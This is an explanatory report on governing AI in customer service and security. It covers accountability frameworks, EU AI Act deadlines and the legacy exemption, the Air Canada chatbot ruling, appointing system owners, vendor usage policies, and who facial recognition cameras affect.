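# Accountability, Impact Assessment and Human Override for AI in Customer Service and Security Decisions

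## The decisions at issue and the frameworks that govern them

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as what to tell a customer, whether to let a payment through, or whom a guard should stop at the door. Guidance on such systems repeatedly recommends the same three safeguards. Someone in the organisation should answer for what the system does (accountability). The organisation should work out in writing whom the system affects before switching it on (impact assessment). A person should be able to reject or reverse what the system produces (human override).

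A customer bought headphones online 35 days ago and asks the shop's chatbot whether she can still get a refund. The chatbot replies that the limit is 30 days. She may give up, argue, or ask for a person.

A man walks into a supermarket to buy milk. A camera above the door captures his face, software compares it with photographs of people the shop wants to keep out, and a guard's phone buzzes. The guard tells him to leave.

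Both shops are deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system on their customers or the public. The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the system or its underlying model. EU law calls the vendor a "provider", and Australian guidance calls it a "developer". A bank that writes its own fraud software is both deployer and vendor. With a chatbot, one company often trains the model, another builds the customer-service product on top of it, and the shop fills in its refund policy, so a wrong answer can start with any of the three.

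The supermarket's stored photographs form a watchlist, the set of people a security system is told to look for. Face-matching software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the deployer or the vendor picks a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or acts. An alert signals that a person or transaction may be a threat. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.80. The man scores 0.83 against the photograph of a known shoplifter, so the guard gets an alert. If he is somebody else, the alert is a false positive, meaning the system flagged or refused someone it should have left alone. A threshold of 0.90 would have prevented this error, but it would also have missed the real shoplifter on a day when poor light lowered his score to 0.86. That is a false negative, a case the system should have caught but missed.

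In refund decisions, too, refusing a valid claim is a false positive and paying a fraudulent one is a false negative. These terms don't cover a chatbot that misquotes the return period to a customer who is only asking, because it hasn't flagged or refused anything. The mistake can still cost her the price of the headphones.

An override is a human decision to reject, change or reverse the system's output. A guard overrides an alert by looking at the photograph, seeing that it shows a different man and letting the shopper continue. A service agent overrides a chatbot's refusal by granting the refund.

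### Why security decisions reach further

In customer-facing decisions, the system answers, refunds or refuses. The customer started the exchange, usually has an order number, and knows which company to complain to. In security decisions, the system selects the person it flags, blocks or ejects, or whose account it closes. To find the few people on a watchlist, a facial recognition camera has to scan every face that comes through the door, including those of children, delivery drivers and people asking for directions. They need not be customers, and most will never learn that their faces were compared with the watchlist. Similarly, when a bank's software blocks a transfer, the person waiting for the money may have no account at that bank and nobody there to call.

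Deployers also have a motive to explain less in security cases, since a detailed reason for a block can help a fraudster get round the next one, but this means innocent people who are blocked also get less explanation.

It makes more sense to sort systems by what their output does to a person than by department or product name, because security decisions can reach people through customer service. If a retailer's fraud software has marked the headphone buyer as a likely abuser of refunds, and the chatbot refuses her for that reason, the customer-service chatbot is applying a security decision.

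### Three voluntary frameworks

No general framework deals specifically with customer service or security decisions. The three that deployers are most likely to encounter cover all kinds of AI, and none is legally binding on its own.

The oldest of these frameworks is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. It is voluntary, applies to any sector and any use, and groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's policies and roles and supports the other three functions, which apply to a particular system. "Map" means establishing what the system is for and whom it affects, "measure" means testing and tracking its risks, and "manage" means acting on them. For the supermarket, mapping would identify the delivery drivers, measuring would produce a count of false alerts,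 and managing might mean raising the threshold or removing the cameras. The framework counts harm to individuals, groups and society as risk, so it covers people who never bought anything. It sets no pass mark, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the actions under each function are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence, which leaves much to the deployer's judgement.

NIST states on its website that version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* is under revision. No new version had appeared by early December 2026, although some blogs already refer to a "2.0". Meanwhile, NIST has added profiles, which apply the framework to particular settings. It published one in July 2024 on generative AI, the technology behind most new chatbots, and a concept note in April 2026 for another on critical infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove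 the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 also lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI systems. This matters a good deal for face matching, and it is unclear how much of it will survive the revision.

Newer NIST documents may also use the term "super intelligence" (SI), because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that the order changes federal vocabulary but not which technologies existing law covers. Deployers can therefore read "SI" in a NIST publication as AI.

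The second framework is a pair of international standards from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, records and reviews for AI. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. An unofficial reference page, ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, calls it the certifiable complement to NIST's framework. The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies, including when to do the assessment and how to document it. This standard came out in May 2025 and is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2025).

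Neither standard is law, though a customer or an insurer can require either one in a contract. A 42001 certificate is evidence that a vendor runs an orderly process, but it does not show how often the vendor's cameras identify the wrong person.

Australia's is the shortest of the three and the easiest to start from. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), published in October 2025, condenses the ten "guardrails" of an earlier voluntary standard into six practices:

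1. Settle who answers for the organisation's AI ("decide who is accountable").
2. Work out whom each system could affect, and prepare for it.
3. Assess the risks of each use and keep them in check.
4. Tell people when and how they are dealing with AI.
5. Try systems out before launch and watch them afterwards.
6. Keep a person able to step in ("maintain human control").

Each practice lists a few steps to take first. The first practice puts a senior leader in charge of AI across the organisation, and later makes a specific person accountable for every system in use. The second calls for channels through which people can challenge a decision, with stronger channels where the impact is more serious. Under the fifth, a buyer asks the supplier for proof of testing, then runs its own tests before launch. The sixth requires points at which a human can pause, override, roll back or shut down the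 system, and a way to keep critical functions running without it.

The guidance also uses a chatbot to show why the same software can need different treatment in different settings. A bot that answers simple questions during business hours, while a staff member can monitor it, is low-risk. The risk grows if the same bot runs day and night, answering harder questions with nobody monitoring it.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* has a longer implementation version for higher-risk uses. Its item on communication policy covers users and affected people who "engage directly with AI systems". This wording suits the headphone buyer, but it is a poor fit for security cases such as that of the man with the milk, who only walked under a camera. Another item asks deployers to record what each affected group needs to know, so the guidance does not leave him out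 entirely, but a deployer could comply fully with the communication item without ever telling him anything.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legally binding. It sorts systems by risk and applies its heaviest duties to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these, stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and biometrics. This group includes software that matches shoppers' faces against a watchlist, but not an ordinary refund chatbot.

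The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its recitals, the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law, put the delay down to late technical standards and to national authorities that member states had not set up in time. The timetable now looks like this:

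| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I |
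| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponed duties include the Act's rules on human checks of high-risk systems, so most of the Act's specific requirements will not apply to the supermarket for another year.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Under these duties, a chatbot's vendor must tell users that they are dealing with AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A shop that buys a chatbot should still check that its own branding does not undermine the notice, since a human name and photograph can easily do so. Fines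 under the Act can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, depending on the infringement, according to a July summary on Mondaq (2026).

Article 50 of the AI Act does little to ensure that the shopper is notified. The law firm Covington, writing about the draft guidelines, noted that deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their bodily features. Checking a face against a watchlist is identification, a separate category in the Act. Any notice the shopper receives is due mainly to data protection law, which applies alongside the AI Act.

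Deployers of either system must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, taking into account the people on whom they use it. The European Union softened this duty in the 2026 regulation, so deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level of literacy. The same regulation already lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias.

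### The dispute over older systems

The new date also affects which systems the Act covers. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private deployers have no such deadline.

This exemption predates the Omnibus. The earlier wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, had the same rule with a cut-off of 2 August 2026, and *Recital 177* of the Act justified it by legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for systems already in use. The Omnibus delayed the cut-off by sixteen months. Every high-risk system that reaches the market in that window would have had to comply under the old schedule but now may not have to.

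Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, collected objections in April, while the change was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and warned that it rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software, for example, may stay outside the Act indefinitely if it is on sale before 2 December 2027 and nobody substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory expected that a large share of the high-risk systems marketed before that date would never have to comply.

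The final text supports Caroli, and in one respect it goes further than her example. According to recital 39 of the 2026 regulation, the first unit sold determines whether every later unit of the same type and model is exempt. If a vendor first sold a face-matching system in the EU in November 2027, a supermarket that bought the same model in 2029 would get an exempt system, provided the design had not changed. Vranken's estimate of scale is harder to assess, because he gave no count of the systems concerned, and a race to market remains a prediction.

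How long an exemption lasts depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Vendors replace and retrain their models often, so if a new matching model counts, many exemptions will end soon. *Recital 177* equates the term with "substantial modification", a concept used elsewhere in the Act, but whether routine updates qualify is still open to argument. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, advice to companies from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, recommends documenting the system's design before the cut-off and controlling changes afterwards. This is sound legal advice, but it gives a vendor that wants to keep its exemption a reason to hold back a redesign, even one that would produce fewer false alerts.

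Others see the postponement differently. ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* reported that industry welcomed the new dates when negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes cosmetic, a way for the EU to buy time.

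The Act's outright prohibitions and data protection law still apply to an exempt system, whatever its age. A deployer cannot tell from the software whether a system is exempt. It has to ask the vendor when that type and model first went on sale in the EU and what has changed in the design since, and keep the answer in writing.

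## Naming the person who answers for the system

Someone has to ask the vendor that question, file the answer, and ask again when the design changes. If nobody is assigned the job, it falls to whoever signed the purchase order, who may have left by then. The usual remedy is to appoint an accountable owner, a named person at the deploying organization who answers for a system's effects and has the power to change or stop it.

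A customer harmed by a system's mistake will normally claim against the company, whoever runs the system inside it, though one airline tried to avoid even that responsibility.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

The best-known ruling on a customer-service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the website, which said that claims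 could not be made after travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, where an employee quoted about 380 Canadian dollars for each flight. There is no evidence that they discussed late claims. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the outward flight and $845.38 for the return, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee conceded that the answer contained "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

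Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. It also argued that the correct rule was on the linked page and that its tariff (the contract terms for its flights) ruled out the claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the first argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called the argument remarkable. This was Rivers's interpretation, since the airline never explained its reasoning.

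Rivers found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements, and found all five. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. Moffatt also lost money as a result, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The tariff argument failed because Air Canada never produced the clause.

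The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. (The written reasons contain two slips of addition, each of $10 and each to Moffatt's disadvantage. The itemised fares give a difference of $670.88.)

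The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to the headphone shop. If the shop allowed refunds for 60 days but its chatbot said 30, a customer who gave up a valid refund as a result would have much the same complaint.

A later American case, Walters v. OpenAI, had different facts and the opposite outcome. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Since Walters was suing a vendor for defamation, the case does not settle whether a similar warning would protect a deployer whose chatbot misstates the deployer's terms to a customer who relies on them.

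The tribunal in Moffatt's case decided who had to pay, not who looks after the chatbot. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it gave no evidence that it had taken care over the chatbot's answers. A named owner who kept a file of tests and corrections could at least have supplied some.

### Appointing an owner

The work starts with a list of the AI systems in use. On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published examples of good and poor practice with AI, and any firm can use the publication's scope as a checklist. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026), it covers AI tools that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier, uses inside another system, or gives to staff to support their decisions. Tools inside other systems are the easiest to overlook.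 A shop that thinks it has no AI may still get a fraud score from its payment processor with every card payment. *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law-firm summary on Mondaq, also advises firms to map outside providers that themselves depend on AI.

Each system needs one person who answers for it. The owner should be senior enough to spend money and overrule colleagues, and close enough to the work to see complaints. The candidate's targets matter too. A head of loss prevention whose bonus depends on reducing theft has a reason to keep a camera's alert threshold low, and no reason to count the shoppers whom guards wrongly send away. Either someone else should answer for the cameras, or false alerts should reduce the bonus.

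When one system feeds another, their owners have to settle who answers for the result. If a chatbot turns down the headphone buyer because the retailer's fraud software marked the buyer as a likely abuser of refunds, the chatbot's owner can say the score was wrong, while the fraud software's owner can reply that the software only produced a score. One workable rule is that the owner of the customer-facing system answers for the refusal and can require the other owner to correct the score.

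The next step is to write down what the owner may do. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to define each accountable person's authority and required competencies, and to give that person the necessary resources. It leaves the particular powers to the organisation. An invented entry for each of the two shops might look like this:

| | Refund chatbot | Face-matching cameras |
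|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Regional operations director |
| Deputy | Evening shift manager | Duty manager at head office |
| Budget | Extra phone staff while the chatbot is off | Extra guards; an independent accuracy test |
| Error data | Transcripts, complaints, refusals that staff reversed | Every alert, with the guard's note on whether it was right |
| May change | The policy text and the topics the chatbot answers | The threshold and the watchlist |
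| May stop | One topic or the whole chatbot | One shop or all of them |
| While it is off | Customers go to the staff queue | Guards work without alerts |

The row on error data is easy to leave out, but the powers listed below it are of little use without that data. An owner who relies only on the vendor's account of how well the cameras perform has no independent basis for changing the threshold.

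Chatbots and security cameras run at night and on weekends, so the owner needs a deputy with the same powers to act when the owner is off duty. A deputy who can only phone the owner just delays the response.

Each handover needs a dated record, because people change jobs more often than companies change systems. The record should list open complaints, recent changes to settings, login details and the vendor's written answers, including the date of first sale, which decides whether an exemption under the EU's AI Act applies. *Governance and accountability in AI*, a checklist from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers some of the paperwork, including evidence that senior management has signed off the risks and a log of every change and new version. It also suggests putting roles in job descriptions and organisation charts. If the new owner's access doesn't work on the day of the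 handover, the old owner should keep the role until it does.

### Can this person stop the system today?

A simple way to test whether an owner's appointment is real is to see if they can stop the system today without asking anyone. Most owners will say they can, so it is better to have them stop it on a quiet morning and time how long it takes.

The drill may show that only the vendor has the login, or that head office controls the cameras and the store's "owner" does not. A contract may charge a penalty for downtime. The owner may have all the necessary permissions but be afraid to use them because nobody has planned how customers will get answers in the meantime.

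Suppose a chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day and 3% of them concern late returns. If it starts giving the wrong time limit, it misinforms 60 customers a day. An owner who can switch off that one topic on the day of the first complaint limits the number misinformed to about 60. If the change has to wait for a committee that meets every two weeks, up to 840 customers can be misinformed.

Some systems can't be switched off entirely. A bank that turned off all its fraud checks would expose its customers to theft and might break the law. The owner of such a system needs a halfway setting, in which the software still scores payments but no longer blocks any by itself, and staff or an older set of rules decide which ones to block. The test then applies to that setting.

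Stopping and restarting need different rules. An unnecessary stop slows service for some hours, and the owner can justify it afterwards. Restarting a system that has just harmed people should require a second signature from someone who has seen what went wrong and what has changed.

### One executive, personal liability or shared duties

Australia's guidance calls for a senior leader responsible for AI across the organisation and a specific person responsible for each system. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's longer version of the guidance lists responsibilities to assign, including the development and deployment of every system, testing, oversight of third parties, and complaints and requests for redress. The people assigned can include contractors. An organisation could therefore follow the guidance and have five people responsible for one chatbot, so it helps to record which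 of them makes the final decision.

British financial firms work under a stricter arrangement, the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for set areas of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can fine that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime covers a bank that blocks a payment or closes an account, but not supermarkets.

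The FCA has decided for now that this regime is enough for AI. In July 2026 it published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. In the FCA's announcement, its chair, Ashley Alder, said that reliance on the regime had been critical to keeping pace. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent asked the FCA to change the accountability model. The October publication added no rules but made the expectations more concrete. Mondaq reports that a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said more bluntly in a speech the same day that senior managers are personally responsible for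 AI systems.

The FCA also found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who governed them. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged, and arrangements the firms added later left gaps in accountability.

Personal liability gives an executive a strong reason to ask questions, but it works less well as the system makes more of the decisions. The Mills Review considers the regime robust for the three modes of using AI it calls Operator, Collaborator and Consultant. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that beyond these modes, systems are more autonomous and more opaque, which strains the regime. It is hard to say what counts as a reasonable step if the executive can't find out why the software acted. The Review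 recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies once decisions are spread across several systems. The question is becoming practical. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey, published on 26 October, had deployed AI agents, though mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

According to Mondaq's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability*, the UK government plans to remove the legal requirements for statements of responsibilities, which set out what each senior manager answers for, and to cut the number of roles that need the regulator's approval in advance. The FCA expected to consult on its part of these reforms before the end of 2026. A bank that has relied on those statements to show who is responsible for its fraud software should keep its own record.

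Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, written for the consulting firm Crowe, argue against naming a single owner because AI has no single point of control. A customer-service department may deploy a chatbot that data scientists trained, engineers monitor and the compliance team governs. When something goes wrong, they write, the cause is usually a handover that each team assumed was another's responsibility. In their view, naming one owner does harm because everyone else relaxes while the owner lacks the means to act.

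Under one proposal, the department that uses the system would be responsible for its performance and for whether the use is appropriate. Technology staff would watch for declining accuracy, compliance or legal staff would handle fairness reviews and impact assessments, and the risk team would track incidents. A matrix would record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each kind of risk.

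This is a good description of how chatbots fail, and a company that follows it will probably catch problems that a single owner would miss. It is weaker as an argument against naming an owner, because Minard and Mellendorf argue against making one person or department responsible for all of a company's AI risk, which is different from naming one person per system. They also want "stewards" in each business unit to approve uses and own outcomes, and they want the company to name in advance who can stop what. Their evidence is remarks from a webinar with financial firms, and one of these, "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk", supports the opposite conclusion at least as well.

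Shared duties also leave open what happens when the people who share them disagree. Suppose the compliance team finds that the supermarket's cameras wrongly flag women more often than men and wants a higher threshold, while the security department objects that this would miss more thieves. Both are doing their jobs, so someone has to decide, and to answer for the decision when a shopper complains or a thief gets through. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* makes a similar point about financial firms, where knowledge of an AI system is typically spread across departments: they must divide responsibilities clearly, but also be able to see the whole.

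The practical approach is to divide the work as Minard and Mellendorf suggest and give one person the final say over each system. A small shop can leave out the matrix, but a bank probably needs both the matrix and an owner for each system, with a senior manager above the owners.

### What the vendor answers for

The vendor knows how it built and tested the model, while the deployer knows its own refund policy and who enters its premises. Their contract should reflect what each side knows. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks the parties to document who monitors performance, who provides human oversight and intervention, and how each side raises faults and disputed outcomes. The owner most needs clauses that provide access to error data, notice before the vendor changes the model, and the right to switch the system off without a penalty. The ICO also advises reviewing contracts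 and service levels after any significant change to the system.

A contract can move costs between the deployer and its vendor, but it doesn't usually change what the deployer owes the customer. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's position that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or large language models. No vendor appeared in Moffatt's case, so the question of whether Air Canada could have recovered the $812.02 from one never came up.

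Companies that build on a general-purpose model also take on its maker's usage policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought new versions into force in November 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to such terms. These are the main provisions for customer service and security:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
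|---|---|---|---|
| Version | In force since 20 November 2026 | In force since 12 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Human review | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | A qualified person reviews high-risk recommendations before use | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions in high-risk domains |
| Telling people about AI | No general duty in this policy | At the start of each chat or in the interface, and to anyone subject to a high-risk decision | Bans passing off AI content as solely human work in order to deceive |
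| Faces | Bans real-time remote identification in public spaces | Bans facial recognition that tracks people without consent | Bans tracking people without consent |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include financial activities and credit, insurance, housing and essential government services. The high-stakes actions include transactions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "automated decisions that have a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in domains such as finance and insurance. Neither policy specifies how thorough the human review or supervision must be.

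Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a reviewer who has the training or experience to evaluate the output, reviews it "meaningfully", and has the authority to change it before anyone relies on it. The 2025 *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs, but the current text covers anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and it lists which recommendations count as high-risk.

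A chatbot that applies a fixed 30-day limit needs no human reviewer under Anthropic's policy, which exempts fixed rules where the model makes no judgement about the individual, but it must still disclose that it is AI. A bank's model that blocks a payment seems to fall within OpenAI's "financial activities". Anthropic's list covers lending decisions and personal advice on investments and tax, but does not mention payment blocks, so the bank might need a human reviewer if it uses OpenAI's model but not if it uses Anthropic's. The supermarket could not run its cameras on either company's models, but it could buy them from a specialist vendor with its own software, to which neither policy applies.

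A deployer that breaks a usage policy can lose its access to the model, but the customer receives no compensation as a result. An owner should therefore treat these policies as a minimum and check them whenever the vendor publishes a new version.

### When the nearest employee takes the blame

Rules that require a human reviewer can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

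One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand with confusing readings, stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash dwelt on the pilots' mistakes. Elish does not deny the mistakes but points out that automation had shaped the conditions in which the crew made them. It had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

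The supermarket guard is in a similar position. He did not choose the cameras, set the threshold or put the photograph on the watchlist, and he may never have been told how often the alerts are wrong. When an alert reaches his phone, he has a few seconds to decide what to do. If a shopper later disputes being ejected, as some in Britain have, the company can truthfully say that a human made the decision.

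Office reviewers can also be held responsible for decisions they had little time to check. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for whether the advice or decision is correct and suitable. That is reasonable for an insurance specialist who has an afternoon to review one file. But if an insurer gives one employee 400 claim refusals to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, the employee has about 67 seconds for each and is still responsible for all of them.

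Deployers can protect against this by stating in writing who is responsible for what. The guard or reviewer is responsible for how they handled the case with the time and information they had, while the owner is responsible for providing that time and information and for setting the threshold and the number of cases. When something goes wrong, the investigation should start with the owner's responsibilities by asking how many alerts the guard received that week, how many were false, and whether anyone had told the guard how many were false. A company that disciplines the guard without asking these questions is likely to keep the same threshold and risk the same accident with the next guard.

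An owner who has no real power over a system can still be blamed when it fails. For example, a company might name a customer-service manager as owner of a chatbot without letting them see its transcripts or switch it off. Anyone offered the role of owner can reasonably ask to run the stop test before accepting it.

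## Listing everyone affected, including people who never agreed

An owner who can stop a system also needs to know whom it might hurt. An affected party is anyone whose interests the system's output can help or harm, whether or not they use it. Customers are easy to list, but many affected parties appear in no company record. Some are non-consenting third parties, people who never agreed to the system and often do not know of it, such as the driver who carries a crate of bread past the supermarket's camera.

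Going through the system three times will find most of them:

1. Follow the data. Whose faces, voices, names or payments enter the system?
2. Follow the output. Whom does someone stop, refuse, charge or send away because of it?
3. Follow the error. Who pays if the output is wrong, in either direction?

### A shop camera and a phone agent

The supermarket's system takes data from everyone who walks in, including staff, and from the people on the watchlist, who are easy to overlook. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain that used facial recognition cameras for three years, kept a list of hundreds of people, according to iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the photographs came from Bunnings' own CCTV and from state police, and that some people on the list were only suspected of violence or crime.

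Tracing the effects of a camera match identifies the person the guard stops, the child with them, and the guard, who may get hit. Tracing the effects of errors adds the innocent shopper who is sent home without their shopping, in front of neighbours, because of a false match. It may also add a cashier, if the camera misses a man who threatened them last month.

A restaurant might use an AI phone agent to take orders. The system receives the caller's voice, name and card number, along with the voice of a friend talking in the caller's kitchen and the address of the grandmother who is getting the pizza. A cook then follows the order the agent produces, and a driver delivers it. If the caller mentions that her son is allergic to nuts and the agent leaves this out of the order, the son suffers most from the mistake, even though he never made the call.

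The table below shows the results, using invented figures for a supermarket with 14,000 visits a week and a restaurant with 1,200 calls a week.

| Group | Rough number | Do they know? | Can they avoid it? | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop camera** | | | | |
| Adult shoppers not on the watchlist | 6,000 a week | If they read the sign | By shopping elsewhere | Control of their face data; for a few, a wrongful ejection |
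| Children with them | 900 a week | Rarely | No | The same, or the sight of a parent being sent away |
| Delivery drivers | 60 a week | Perhaps | Not without losing work | Control of their face data; a delivery job |
| People on the watchlist | 300 | If the shop told them | By staying away | Access to a food shop, even if the listing is a mistake |
| Staff | 80 | Yes | By changing jobs | Their safety when the camera misses someone |
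| **Phone agent** | | | | |
| Callers | 1,200 calls a week | If the greeting tells them | By ordering another way | Card details, a correct order |
| People whom callers name | 120 a week | No | No | Their address, private facts |
| People in the background | 240 a week | No | No | A private conversation |
| People who eat the food | 2,400 a week | No | No | Their health |

The figures in the number column only need to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. A door counter and the delivery log will supply most of the figures for the camera, and someone can estimate those for the phone agent by listening to fifty calls. Rough figures are enough to show that this shop scans 20 adult shoppers a week for each person on its list. Most people on the list will not come in that week.

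The list is probably incomplete if every row is a kind of customer, or if the answer under "Do they know?" is always yes. If someone who fits no row complains, a row is missing. Staff belong in the camera's table even though nobody bought the camera to watch them. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch told Information Age (*Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia*, 2026) that retailers could easily use face matching to monitor their employees, for instance to time toilet breaks.

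A chain should also check whether one table can cover all its shops, because a branch beside a school scans far more children than one on an industrial estate.

### Why a sign is not consent

People consent to a system when they agree to it and could have refused. A shop can give notice by putting up a sign that tells people what its system does, but even a clear sign doesn't mean that anyone has agreed.

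Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), sets out four elements of valid consent in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), its guide for shops. The person must have adequate information beforehand, agree voluntarily, give consent that is current and specific, and have the capacity to understand and communicate it. A sign can help inform shoppers, but it doesn't show that a particular shopper read it or felt free not to enter. Harwood Andrews' *Is Facial Recognition Technology Breaching Your Privacy?* (2021) describes an earlier case in which the OAIC rejected signs at 7-Eleven shops that read "by entering the store you consent". The regulator held that walking in past a notice is not the express consent that face data requires.

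Retailers still rely on the idea that people who enter a shop have consented. Blackwell reports in *Hamilton Bunnings to trial facial recognition tech* that when Bunnings brought the technology to New Zealand, its manager Melissa Haines said anyone uncomfortable with it could choose to stay out. That is a real choice for someone with three hardware shops nearby, but much less of one for a woman without a car whose town has a single supermarket, with the next one 45 kilometres away. She walks in past the sign because she needs food, so her entry is no evidence that she agrees to anything. Her position gets worse each time a competitor installs the same cameras.

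Even with better signs, a security system that looks for people who do not want to be found cannot let everyone refuse. If the supermarket opened a side door without a camera for people who object, everyone on the watchlist would use it. A shop that runs such a system should therefore not describe its customers as consenting. It needs some other justification, and the law has to define what counts as one.

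Consent is more realistic where the business deals with each person before they arrive. A gym could ask for consent when someone joins. A business following the OAIC's guide would check whether people who refuse have another way in that leaves them no worse off. At a gym, that might be showing a membership card at the desk.

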